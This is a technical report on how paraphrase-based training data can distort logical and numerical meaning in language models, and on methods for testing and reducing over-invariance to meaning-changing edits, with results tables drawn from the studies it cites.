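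## Why are logical and numerical statements easier to spoil?

Logical and numerical statements are easy to spoil because one or two short words can determine what follows from them. Dropping "only" from "only if" leaves a fluent sentence on the same subject, but the answer attached to the original may now be wrong. Rewriting by the rules of logic avoids this in principle, though a program can make errors when translating between English and formulas. The few experiments that train models on such rewrites have had mixed results.

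### Small changes that alter the answer

Each rewording in this table sounds natural but changes the meaning. The pairs are invented, because no one seems to have published counts of how often paraphrasing models make each mistake.

| Original | Faulty rewording | A case where the original is true and the rewording false |
|---|---|---|
| Patients joined the trial only if they were over 50. | Patients joined the trial if they were over 50. | Everyone who joined was over 50, but one 60-year-old stayed out. |
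| Not all the patients recovered. | None of the patients recovered. | Eight out of ten recovered. |
| At least three patients had headaches. | Three patients had headaches. | Five had headaches. |
| The doctor did not say that the drug was safe. | The doctor said that the drug was not safe. | The doctor never mentioned the drug. |
| Costs fell by 20%. | Costs fell to 20% of their old level. | Costs fell from $100 to $80. |

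The third pair depends on how the reader interprets "three". Most people would take it to mean exactly three, but strictly speaking, the sentence is also true if five patients had headaches.

The first pair is easiest to analyse in logical form. Let J(x) mean that patient x joined the trial and O(x) that x was over 50. The symbol ∀x means "for every patient x", and the arrow means "if … then":

- Only if: ∀x (J(x) → O(x))
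- If: ∀x (O(x) → J(x))

An arrow statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. For the 60-year-old who stayed out, O is true and J is false, so the first formula is true and the second is false.

Whether the mistake spoils a training example depends on the question, so the same paraphrase can be good enough for teaching a fact but wrong for teaching an inference. One question might be "Maria was 60. Did she join the trial?" The original statement doesn't answer this, but the reworded one implies that she did. If the question is "Which age did the trial use as its limit?", the answer is 50 with either wording.

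### Why filters miss these errors

The two statements about the trial share nine of their ten distinct words, a word overlap of 0.90. This is within the limits of 0.3 and 0.95 used in the sign-language study described earlier.

Embedding similarity has the same weakness. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation higher, and the ninth gave both 0.95. One model scored the paraphrase at 0.82 and the negation at 0.94, so any similarity threshold low enough to keep the paraphrase would also keep the negation.

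The same thing happened in a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated for equivalence. The negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase in about 23% of the pairs rated nearly equivalent and 52% of those rated roughly equivalent. Cao concludes that these models give more weight to topic and sentence structure than to negation. That may suit a search engine, since a person looking for texts about a claim may also want those that deny it.

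Changes can be even harder to detect in long sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grants, more than 30 words long, had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "very well" added. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a reworded math problem only if it contains the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times. This check catches a 20 changed to a 30, but it would miss "at least 3" changed to "3", or "by 20%" changed to "to 20%". The prompt tells the paraphrasing model not to add or remove conditions, but the automatic check covers only the numbers.

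Testing entailment in both directions is better suited to catching paraphrases that change the logic, because an "if" statement and its "only if" counterpart don't follow from each other. But the model that runs the test has to understand words like "if" and "only" itself. *RobustLR* (2022) found that models trained on deductive reasoning were inconsistent when the logic of a problem changed, especially with negation.

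### Logical equivalence is a different kind of rewording

Two statements are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same cases. In these examples, P means "the alarm is on" and Q means "the door is locked". The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or":

| Law | Formula | Equivalent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | P → Q ≡ ¬Q → ¬P | "If the alarm is on, the door is locked." / "If the door is not locked, the alarm is not on." |
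| Double negation | P ≡ ¬¬P | "The alarm is on." / "It is not true that the alarm is not on." |
| De Morgan | ¬(P ∧ Q) ≡ ¬P ∨ ¬Q | "It is not true that the alarm is on and the door is locked." / "The alarm is not on, or the door is not locked." |
| Material implication | P → Q ≡ ¬P ∨ Q | "If the alarm is on, the door is locked." / "The alarm is not on, or the door is locked." |

An ordinary paraphrase of the first statement, such as "Whenever the alarm is on, the door is locked", keeps its logical structure. The laws change that structure while keeping most of the words. A model asked for natural rewordings is unlikely to write "It is not true that the alarm is not on", so ordinary paraphrase augmentation gives the fine-tuned model little practice with such forms.

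The laws of logic don't fit every English sentence. Contraposition would turn "If you are hungry, there is soup in the fridge" into "If there is no soup in the fridge, you are not hungry", which changes the meaning because the original "if" introduces an offer, not a logical condition. Rewriting by rule is therefore safest on puzzles, contracts and similar texts in which "if" states a real condition.

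Rewriting a statement in a logically equivalent form can change a capable model's answer. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules in multi-step reasoning problems using material implication, double negation and De Morgan's laws. GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than between repeated runs of the original problems. Explaining the laws in the prompt barely helped. Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

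Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail because they don't recognise equivalence, not simply because the rewritten problems are harder. When they compared two rewritten versions of the same problems, GPT-o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% and from wrong to right on 10.8%. If one version were much harder, most changes would go in one direction. But accuracy was up to 20 points lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals, so greater difficulty may still explain part of that gap. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) also edited the logical form of problems and found inconsistent reasoning in models of every size and family it tested.

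A model can also look stable because it ignores the rules. Bao and Fu (2025), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, fine-tuned three small models on chains of rules such as "green things are cold" and "cold things are rough". All three answered every original test question correctly. Rewriting the rules with a single logical law lowered accuracy by at most 4.75 points. Combining two to five laws lowered Qwen2 1.5B's accuracy to 64.5% but hardly affected the other two models.

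When Bao and Fu removed a rule that the conclusion needed, accuracy fell to between 25% and 29.5%. They call this near chance, but guessing on true-or-false questions would give about 50%. A model would score 25% if it repeated its old answers after three out of four correct answers had changed. Bao and Fu suspect that the models had learned the usual chain of reasoning and completed it without checking each step.

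### Rewriting by rule

In rule-based rewriting, a program turns a sentence into a formula, applies a logical law to get an equivalent formula, and turns the result back into a sentence. For example, "All unstable things are kinetic" becomes ∀x (Unstable(x) → Kinetic(x)). Contraposition changes this to ∀x (¬Kinetic(x) → ¬Unstable(x)), or "Anything that is not kinetic is not unstable".

The middle step guarantees that the answer stays correct. A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every case where all the premises are true. An equivalent premise is true in the same cases as the one it replaces, so the same conclusions follow. The answer "uncertain" also stays correct, because it applies when neither the conclusion nor its denial follows.

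The guarantee doesn't cover converting text into formulas or formulas back into text. If the program parses "only if" as "if", it will produce equivalents of the wrong formula. *LFC-DA* (2025), for example, extracts formulas with a parser and hand-written rules, searches for equivalents, and has a language model write them out as text, so errors could enter during extraction or writing.

Some methods add statements instead of replacing them. *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) uses contraposition and the transitive law, by which "green things are cold" and "cold things are rough" imply "green things are rough". The new statement can safely be added to the two premises, but it can't replace them because it doesn't imply that green things are cold.

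### Training on equivalent premises

The most direct test of such training comes from a Japanese master's thesis, Tanaka (田中, 2024), *言語モデルの信頼性向上にむけて* ("Towards more reliable language models"). It extends FOLIO, a dataset in which a model reads several premises and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. An automatic pipeline reworded 347 premises. For a second version, Tanaka checked the formulas and wrote the final sentences by hand, producing 335 reworded premises.

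Both versions combined the original and reworded premises in every possible way, so a few hundred sentences were enough to add about 3,600 problems to the 1,004 in the training set. Combining premises this way also multiplies errors. If a problem has five premises with one rewording each, there are 2⁵ = 32 versions of it, and a single faulty rewording appears in 16 of them. If 5% of rewordings are faulty, each version has on average a 1 − 0.975⁵ chance, or about 12%, of containing at least one. With several reworded premises per problem, the share of problems with a faulty premise can therefore exceed the error rate of the paraphrases, unlike the share of wrong examples in the previous section's calculation. However, not every faulty premise changes the answer.

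The thesis also trained models on ordinary paraphrases from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with as many added problems as in the hand-checked version. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. Agreement is the share of rewritten test problems on which the model gave the same answer as on the original, and accuracy covers both kinds of problem:

| Added to the training set | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
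| Nothing | 74% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 86% | 33% |
| GPT-4 paraphrases | 86% | 44% |
| Equivalents, automatic | 75% | 40% |
| Equivalents, checked by hand | 86% | 52% |

GPT-3.5's paraphrases made the model more consistent but left its accuracy no better than guessing among three answers. (The thesis text describes a fall in agreement, but the published figures show a rise.) The hand-checked equivalents improved both consistency and accuracy, while the automatic ones improved neither by much. Tanaka also found wrong formulas in a sample of the first step's output. Neither the automatic rewordings nor the GPT paraphrases have a published error rate, so we can't tell from these results how much drift is harmful.

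The gain from hand-checking is also uncertain. On the original problems, the thesis reports 44% for the model without augmentation in one table and 51% in another, so the hand-checked model's 55% is an improvement of either 11 points or 4. With only 204 such problems, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test rewordings were also the same type as those in the hand-checked training set, which favours the model trained on it.

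Even the hand-checked equivalents hurt the larger Llama 2 13B. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 40%. Agreement stayed high, falling only from 95% to 92%, because the model had mostly learned to answer "true".

These experiments tested a narrow kind of equivalence. Of the 334 rewrites listed by type in the hand-checked training set, 322 turned "All X are Y" into "If something is X, it is Y" or made a similar change, which many ordinary paraphrasers could also do. The thesis therefore provides little evidence about contraposition or De Morgan's laws.

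Liu and colleagues' method, LoGIST, gives the model a separate description of each problem's logic instead of training it on equivalent wordings. It turns the premises into a decision diagram that is the same for all equivalent versions, then feeds a numerical summary of the diagram into the model's layers. With LoGIST, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 15.8% of problems with mixed rewrites, compared with 19.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. With two kinds of reinforcement learning, LoGIST reduced the rate from 30.6% to 13.9% and from 37.1% to 16.6%. Writing the diagram into the prompt as text didn't help, and after ordinary fine-tuning it raised the rate from 19.0% to 21.3%.

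### When the extra logic goes into the prompt

Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, added logically equivalent text to the passages and answer options of existing training examples instead of making new ones. The questions came from logical reasoning exams. For the test, the researchers changed the task rather than the wording of the problem, by shuffling the options and replacing the correct one with "none of the other options is correct".

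The table gives the accuracy of Alpaca 7B on three datasets:

| Equivalents added to | ReClor | LogiQA | LogiQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 27.2% | 22.7% | 15.5% |
| Training prompts only | 4.4% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Training and test prompts | 48.0% | 36.9% | 22.4% |

Adding equivalents only in training was very harmful, although the paper's abstract presents the method as a way to improve generalisation. A likely cause is the mismatch in format, since the model was trained on extended prompts and tested on short ones. The scores of about 5% also suggest a problem other than confused logic, because random guessing among four options would give 25%.

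Adding logically equivalent statements to the test prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on ReClor from 13.1% to 87.7% without any training. This gain may not reflect better reasoning. If the program could extend the ordinary options but not "none of the other options is correct", the missing extension would have revealed the right answer.

### Changing the order of the facts

*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) presents MEND, a method that shuffles the sentences of a problem and inserts irrelevant facts while keeping the answer correct. MEND does not reword the problem, which the researchers leave to future work, so it is not paraphrase augmentation in the usual sense.

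The problems come from a generator that builds a tree of named quantities and describes each link with a fixed template. In the arithmetic version, some quantities have given values and the rest are sums, differences, products or squares of others. The logical version uses "and", "or" and "not". Each sentence names the quantities it refers to, so shuffling the sentences can't change the answer.

The answer to an ordinary word problem often depends on the order of its sentences. For example, in "Ann has 5 apples. She gives away 2. She doubles what she has," Ann ends up with 6 apples. If the second and third sentences swap places, she ends up with 8.

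Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems and tested it with the facts in three orders. One comparison model trained on varied solutions instead of varied questions. Another method left the ordinary model unchanged but had it answer eight paraphrases of each question and take the most common answer:

| Method | Facts in solution order | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
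| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Varied solutions | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
| Vote over eight paraphrases | 64.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| MEND | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

MEND almost eliminated the effect of order. Varying the solutions did little to reduce it, so the kind of variation matters. For a smaller model with 1 billion weights, MEND raised average accuracy on reversed problems from 26.9% to 71.4%, but lowered accuracy on the hardest problems in solution order from 23.0% to 11.5%.

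Paraphrasing at answer time helped when the facts were out of order but lowered the score by 13 points when the facts were already in the right order. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to paraphrases that disturbed the order. Some paraphrases may also have changed a number or a relation, but the published results don't include a check for this.

### Statements about clinical trials

An older system shows how logical and numerical errors look in a practical task. Guimarães, Martins and Magalhães (2024), in *Lisbon Computational Linguists at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to decide whether a statement follows from a report on a breast cancer trial or contradicts it. The test contained 500 base statements and 5,000 altered versions:

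| Type of statement | Errors |
|---|---|
| Base statement | 99 of 500 (19.8%) |
| Paraphrase | 344 of 1,500 (22.9%) |
| Numerical paraphrase | 58 of 224 (25.9%) |
| Contradiction | 293 of 1,500 (19.5%) |
| Numerical contradiction | 24 of 276 (8.7%) |
| Extra text added at the end | 609 of 1,500 (40.6%) |

The error rate was highest for added text, which the training data did not include. The differences between base statements and paraphrases are small. If the groups were independent samples, neither the 3-point gap for paraphrases nor the 6-point gap for numerical paraphrases would be statistically reliable. The low error rate on numerical contradictions doesn't prove that the model interpreted numbers correctly, because a model biased towards answering "contradiction" would do well on those statements and worse on numerical paraphrases that follow from the report.

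The same study compared training sets of different sizes. Consistency here measures whether the model gives the same answer to equivalent statements, and faithfulness measures whether it changes its answer when the meaning changes:

| Training set | Examples | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 1,700 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| With hand-checked paraphrases and negations | 2,344 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
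| With further automatic ones | 3,720 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Originals with only automatic ones | 11,011 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Guimarães and colleagues suspect that poor automatically generated statements limited results from the largest set, which had five unchecked paraphrases of every original. But the share of negated statements also fell, from at least a third of the additions in the 3,720-example set to about 9% in the largest. That could explain the lower faithfulness even if every paraphrase were correct. The balance between the two answers also changed, and the table gives only the best result for each set.

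### The unmeasured threshold

No published study seems to have tested how the number or error rate of paraphrases affects a model's logical consistency, so the point at which paraphrases start to damage it appears to be unmeasured.

The clinical-trial study comes closest, but it changed the amount, quality and type of added text together. The FOLIO thesis compared different kinds of rewording at a single size. Bao and colleagues varied the share of altered examples from 0% to 50% while keeping the training set the same size, but they altered the answer options rather than the wording. On ReClor, accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.8% to 41.4% with 10% altered examples and fell to 15.4% with 50%. This is a kind of threshold, but it can't be applied to paraphrases.

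*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) is also only indirectly relevant, because it varied the amount of ordinary labelled data, not paraphrases. It tested symmetry, which requires that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, and transitivity, which requires a chain of inferences to hold from end to end. More data reduced violations of symmetry but not of transitivity, so improving one measure of logical consistency doesn't necessarily improve another.

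The BECEL dataset, used in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024), already provides tests for such an experiment. It pairs inputs with negated, paraphrased and reversed versions and gives the correct label for each. A researcher could start with hand-checked equivalents and replace 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of them with versions that contain a known error, such as "if" for "only if". Keeping the number of examples and training updates fixed would isolate the effect of the errors. A second series of runs could hold the error rate constant and vary K.

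## Can training make a model ignore changes of wording that matter?

Training can make a model ignore wording changes that matter if every rewording in the training data keeps the original meaning. The clearest evidence comes from 2022 experiments that replaced words with synonyms in the training data of small models. No published study seems to have tested whether full paraphrases have the same effect on a current language model. Adding examples in which a small edit changes the answer reduces the problem, but a model can learn to rely on the edit as a shortcut.

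### Why a flipped question can look closer than a paraphrase

Here are three invented questions, with the word overlap used earlier:

| Question | Answer | Word overlap with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Which planet has the shortest year? | Mercury | – |
| Name the planet that takes the least time to go round the Sun. | Mercury | 0.13 |
| Which planet has the longest year? | Neptune | 0.71 |

A model that answers "Mercury" to all three is over-invariant. It would still get a perfect score on a test of paraphrases, because such a test contains only the first two questions.

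Paraphrase augmentation trains on the first two questions, both with the answer "Mercury". A model could fit both by answering "Mercury" to any question about planets and time, relying on a shared cue like the word "gas" in the earlier example. Only training on the third question would rule that out. Every answer in this training set is correct, unlike those for the mislabelled logical paraphrases in the previous section.

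Training on the first question alone wouldn't rule it out either. But adding the paraphrase trains the model to give the same answer when the word "shortest" is missing, which might weaken its attention to that word.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, explain the risk in terms of distance. Suppose d measures how far apart two texts are in a model's internal representation. For an original x, a faithful rewording x⁺ and a flipped version x⁻, it can happen that

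d(x, x⁺) > d(x, x⁻).

If training makes the model give one answer to every input at least as close to the original as x⁺, x⁻ gets that answer too, because it lies within the same distance. The embedding models in the previous section often placed a sentence's negation closer to it than its paraphrase. Researchers had already found the same effect in image classifiers.

### The trade-off between synonyms and antonyms

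Chen, Ji and Evans tested this on BERT and RoBERTa. Their main dataset was MNLI, where the task is to determine whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained the models with SAFER, an existing method that replaces random words in a sentence with near-synonyms each time the sentence appears in training.

They then attacked the trained models in two ways. The synonym attack replaces as many words as needed and succeeds if the model's answer changes from correct to incorrect. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. In one example, the first sentence says that employers are still driving, and the second says that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. When the attack changed "employers" to "employee" in the second sentence, BERT still assigned a 99.5% probability that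 the second sentence followed from the first.

The table gives the results for RoBERTa on MNLI and on QQP, a set of question pairs that the model labels as duplicates or not. Lower attack success is better:

| Training | MNLI accuracy | MNLI synonym attacks | MNLI antonym attacks | QQP synonym attacks | QQP antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% | 18.9% | 40.5% |
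| A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% | 13.0% | 42.4% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% | 4.9% | 46.1% |
| Balanced training | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks on MNLI by about two thirds but raised that of antonym attacks by 11 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. Across the study's four datasets, SAFER raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 2 to 11 points. The increase was larger with smaller training batches, which Chen, Ji and Evans take as a sign that the model overfits the synonym swaps.

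The trade-off isn't inevitable. A2T, a milder method that trains on substitutions chosen to fool the model, reduced the success rate of synonym attacks by about a third and barely changed that of antonym attacks on RoBERTa. On QQP, it reduced the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%. The effect of training also depends on the type of edit. When the attack added or removed a "not" instead of using an antonym, SAFER made the models worse on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

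Some of the measured harm may not be real. Changing "the weather is great, we should go out" to "the weather is bad, we should go out" doesn't affect whether the speaker recommends going out, so a model is right to keep its answer, but the unchanged answer still counts as a successful attack. Chen, Ji and Evans limited the problem by choosing tasks in which antonyms usually change the answer and by excluding labels that an antonym was unlikely to change.

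SAFER replaces words with their nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, which can also change the meaning. For example, such a swap can turn "the whole race of human kind" into "the whole competition of human kind". Some of the over-invariance could therefore come from substitutions that change the meaning rather than from correct synonyms.

These experiments also differ from paraphrase augmentation as developers now use it. A synonym swap replaces individual words and keeps their order, so it directly trains the model to treat individual words as unimportant. A full paraphrase also changes the sentence structure, so the model may have to work out the meaning of the whole sentence to recognize what the versions share. That could weaken the effect, but the 2022 study doesn't test this.

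### Pulling paraphrases together and pushing opposites apart

Balanced training, the last row of the table, adds a contrastive loss. For each original, a program makes one version with synonyms (x⁺) and one with an antonym (x⁻). The better of two variants minimises

L = L_task + λ · max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + m).

L_task is the usual loss on the original example, λ is a weight, and m is the margin by which the antonym version should be farther from the original than the synonym version. Distances run from 0 to 1, and Chen, Ji and Evans set m to 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 from the original and the antonym version is 0.1 from it, the added loss is 1.1. Changing those distances to 0.1 and 0.7 reduces the added loss to 0.4.

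The contrastive instruction tuning described earlier also pushes examples apart, but its contrasting examples keep the instruction and change the input. Here the contrasting example is a copy of the original with one decisive word changed, which is the kind of change an over-invariant model misses.

On MNLI, balanced training lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on RoBERTa from 55.9% to 33.0%. It lowered the success rate of synonym attacks only from 30.9% to 27.5%, while SAFER lowered it by 21 points. A developer who expects many reworded inputs and few deliberate reversals of meaning might therefore still prefer SAFER.

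The antonym result is also easier to achieve than it looks. Training and testing both used antonyms from the same dictionary, WordNet, so the model may have learned to react to those words. The attack also counts as a failure whenever the model changes its answer, even if the new answer is wrong. On MNLI, which has three labels, a lower attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the flipped sentence. QQP has only two labels, so a changed answer is usually the right one. The antonym attack's success rate on QQP fell from 40.5% to 13.0%.

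A more recent system applies the same idea to full back-translations. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, trained a small model to judge whether a document supports a claim. They used about 330 labelled examples. A first stage of training pulls together the back-translated versions of each example and pushes apart supported and unsupported claims about the same document. A second stage trains the model on the original labels. The table gives average F1 over 11 tasks:

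| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 76.8 |
| Originals and back-translations, no contrastive stage | 77.3 |
| Contrastive stage with random opposing pairs | 76.2 |
| Contrastive stage with opposing claims about the same document | 81.0 |

Plain augmentation added half a point, and the full method added more than four. The choice of opposing pairs seems crucial. Claims about different documents often differ in topic, so a model can separate them without checking whether the documents support them.

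The gain is uneven across tasks, however. On WiCE, the full method scored 56.4, compared with 69.9 for plain augmentation. The researchers set each task's decision threshold to maximise F1 on supported claims, which can favour a model that labels too many claims as supported. The version with random opposing pairs was the worst overall, yet it beat the full method on four of the 11 tasks. The average therefore doesn't directly measure how well the model detects a small change.

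The method also discards opposing pairs that the model currently scores as almost as similar as two paraphrases. Chen, Lin and colleagues do this because such pairs may contain translation errors or doubtful labels. Discarding them and favouring the harder pairs among the rest raised average F1 from 78.6 to 81.0. But the discarded pairs could include a correct claim and a version of it with one decisive word changed.

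### Contrast sets and counterfactuals

A developer can also train directly on flipped examples with their new answers. A *contrast set* consists of test items with small edits that usually change the correct answer. Similar edited examples are more often called *counterfactuals* when they are used as training data.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a hand-built English grammar to edit sentence pairs automatically. Some of their edits change the answer and others keep it. They trained RoBERTa-large with and without the edited pairs and tested it on new ones from MNLI:

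| Edit | Correct answer | Accuracy without edited pairs | Accuracy with edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence in the future tense, second in the past | Becomes "neutral" | 5.4% | 99.1% |
| First sentence in the past tense, second in the future | Becomes "neutral" | 42.0% | 99.6% |
| "May" added to the first sentence | Becomes "neutral" | 15.1% | 99.1% |
| "Alice is driving" becomes "It is Alice who is driving" | Unchanged | 85.2% | 89.8% |
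| Active becomes passive | Unchanged | 91.0% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at about 90%. In this test, learning to respond to changes of meaning didn't make the model less stable under rewording that kept the meaning the same.

But 99% is suspiciously high. A simple rule produced the new labels, and three experts agreed with it on only 76% of a sample of answer-changing edits. For example, the rule labels "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating" as neutral, although they contradict each other. A model that matches the rule more often than experts do has probably learned that "may" and mismatched tenses go with "neutral". Li, Lin and colleagues mention this possibility. The model still applied what it had learned to some new combinations of edits, with accuracy between 76% and 98%.

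More varied edits make such a trick harder to learn. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) start from passages that a question-answering system retrieves but that answer a slightly different question. For "Who is the captain of Richmond Football Club?", the system also finds passages about the reserve team or earlier captains. A second model then writes questions that those passages answer, such as who captained the team in 1994. A filter keeps a new question only if at least five of six models give the intended answer.

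Researchers added one counterfactual to each of 90,000 training examples. They measured how often a model that answered the original question correctly also answered a closely related one correctly. This rate rose from 64.7% to 76.2% when the related question was about a different person or thing, and from 52.9% to 66.1% when it asked something different about the same one. For a control model trained on an equal number of other questions from the original passages, the rates fell to 55.6% and 43.1%, so extra data doesn't explain the gain. Both test sets came from the same generator as the training data. On three test sets from other sources, the gains were only 1 to 4 points.

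Adding more counterfactuals didn't help for long. Here is the share of exactly correct answers on four question sets as the number per original increased:

| Counterfactuals per original | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | AdversarialQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 53.4% | 28.2% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 54.1% | 28.3% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 70.7% | 52.5% | 26.6% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 70.2% | 51.8% | 27.5% | 46.8% |

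Paranjape and colleagues conclude that three or more counterfactuals per original can hurt performance. The declines are small, and each figure comes from a single run, while results typically vary by about half a point between runs. Errors are a plausible cause, because about a quarter of the counterfactuals were still wrong after filtering. At that rate, 12.5% of the training set is wrong with one counterfactual per original and 20% with four, as calculated in the section on numbers of paraphrases. Going from one to four also reduces the originals from half of the training set to a fifth.

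A training set can include both changes that a model should notice and changes that it should ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes how to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers, on pairs of answers. In some pairs, a language model has made one answer worse in a way that matters, and the reward model is trained to prefer the other. In other pairs, the answers differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the question, and the reward model is trained to rate them as equal.

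### Do recent models ignore decisive words?

Large models also miss small changes of meaning, but the evidence doesn't connect this with paraphrase augmentation. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 programming problems from LeetCode. In one part of the study, Claude altered the problems in up to ten successive steps, changing one decisive word each time, such as "maximum" to "minimum". The researchers then ran each model's program on the tests for the original problem, and 46% of the programs passed, presumably because they solved the original problem instead of the altered one.

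Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted to the change. Some of those programs may simply have been wrong, since the models also failed on about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. But some of the passing programs may have been right, because an edited problem can have the same answers on the original tests. The 54% covers all the steps rather than a single changed word, and the models ignored fewer changes as the edits accumulated.

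The study trained no models, and its results suggest a different cause. When the researchers replaced a descriptive function name with a neutral one, the share of programs that still passed the original tests fell from 46% to 34%. The descriptive name seems to have prompted the models to reproduce a familiar solution. A model that has seen a famous problem many times in its original training can reproduce the solution without training on paraphrases.

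Newer models have a similar weakness with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be an acceptable answer. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. People rarely ask such questions, so a model could treat the "not" as a mistake, but the researchers kept only grammatical, unambiguous questions.

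Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If paraphrase augmentation makes a model more confident in its trained answers, it might also make the model worse at handling negation. This is only a conjecture, because the study compares different questions rather than the same model before and after such training.

Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B on negated factual questions from PopQA and tested it on new ones from there and from five other datasets. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, and with their own method, ALiT:

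| Training | Changed its answer, PopQA | Changed its answer, other datasets | New answer of the right kind, other datasets | Variety of answers, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 73.6% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Variety is the share of answers in a category, such as cities, that differ from the most common answer. After supervised fine-tuning, variety was only 8%, so the model had mostly learned one stock answer for each category. When that was the answer to be avoided, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% before training. DPO made the model abandon its old answer almost every time, but nearly half of the new answers on the other datasets were of the wrong kind, for example something other than a city.

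ALiT doesn't prescribe a new answer. It starts from the scores (logits) that the untrained model gives to possible next words and exaggerates the change that negation already causes:

target = logits(original) + β · [logits(negated) − logits(original)]

It raises β from 1 until another answer beats the original by a set margin, which is larger when the model was more confident in the original. Another loss term keeps the answers to ordinary questions close to what they were. All three methods changed accuracy on the original questions by no more than a point. The experiment didn't include paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether the model became more or less stable under harmless rewording.

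### Testing stability and sensitivity together

To detect over-invariance after fine-tuning, a developer needs paraphrases of the test items and flipped versions, which are edited so that the correct answer changes. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of reasoning in small GPT-2 models, uses two scores that suit the flipped versions. Suppose the correct answer is A before the edit and B after it. *Contrast consistency* is the share of all pairs on which the model answers A and then B. *Counterfactual responsiveness* is the same share among only the pairs where the model first answered A. If a model gets 80% of the originals right and both versions right in 60% of pairs, its contrast consistency is 60% and its counterfactual responsiveness is 75% (60/80).

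*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests whether models that match captions to images tolerate rewording and still notice changes in meaning. One measure is the average change in the model's match score when a program rewords the caption. The other is how often the model scores the true caption above one with a wrong object, colour or number, where chance is 50%.

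Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They reworded the questions and also replaced the X-ray with a blank image or another patient's X-ray. Replacing the image is comparable to changing a word that matters, because the correct answer may change. The 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answers under rewording for only 9.4% of questions. But it also gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when the image was blank, so some of that stability evidently came from ignoring the image. The 4-billion-weight version changed its answers under rewording for 18.2% of questions and gave the same answer with a blank image 66.4% of the time.

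Sadanandan and Behzadan describe this as a trade-off between stability and use of the image, but there is little evidence that the trade-off is general. The evidence covers three models, and the least stable, CheXagent, relied on the image less than the smaller MedGemma did. On a wider set of questions about the same hospital's X-rays, the larger MedGemma was less stable than the smaller one. Holding one internal feature of the smaller MedGemma fixed reduced answer changes by 31% and made the model rely less on the text alone, so stability and use of the image can improve together.

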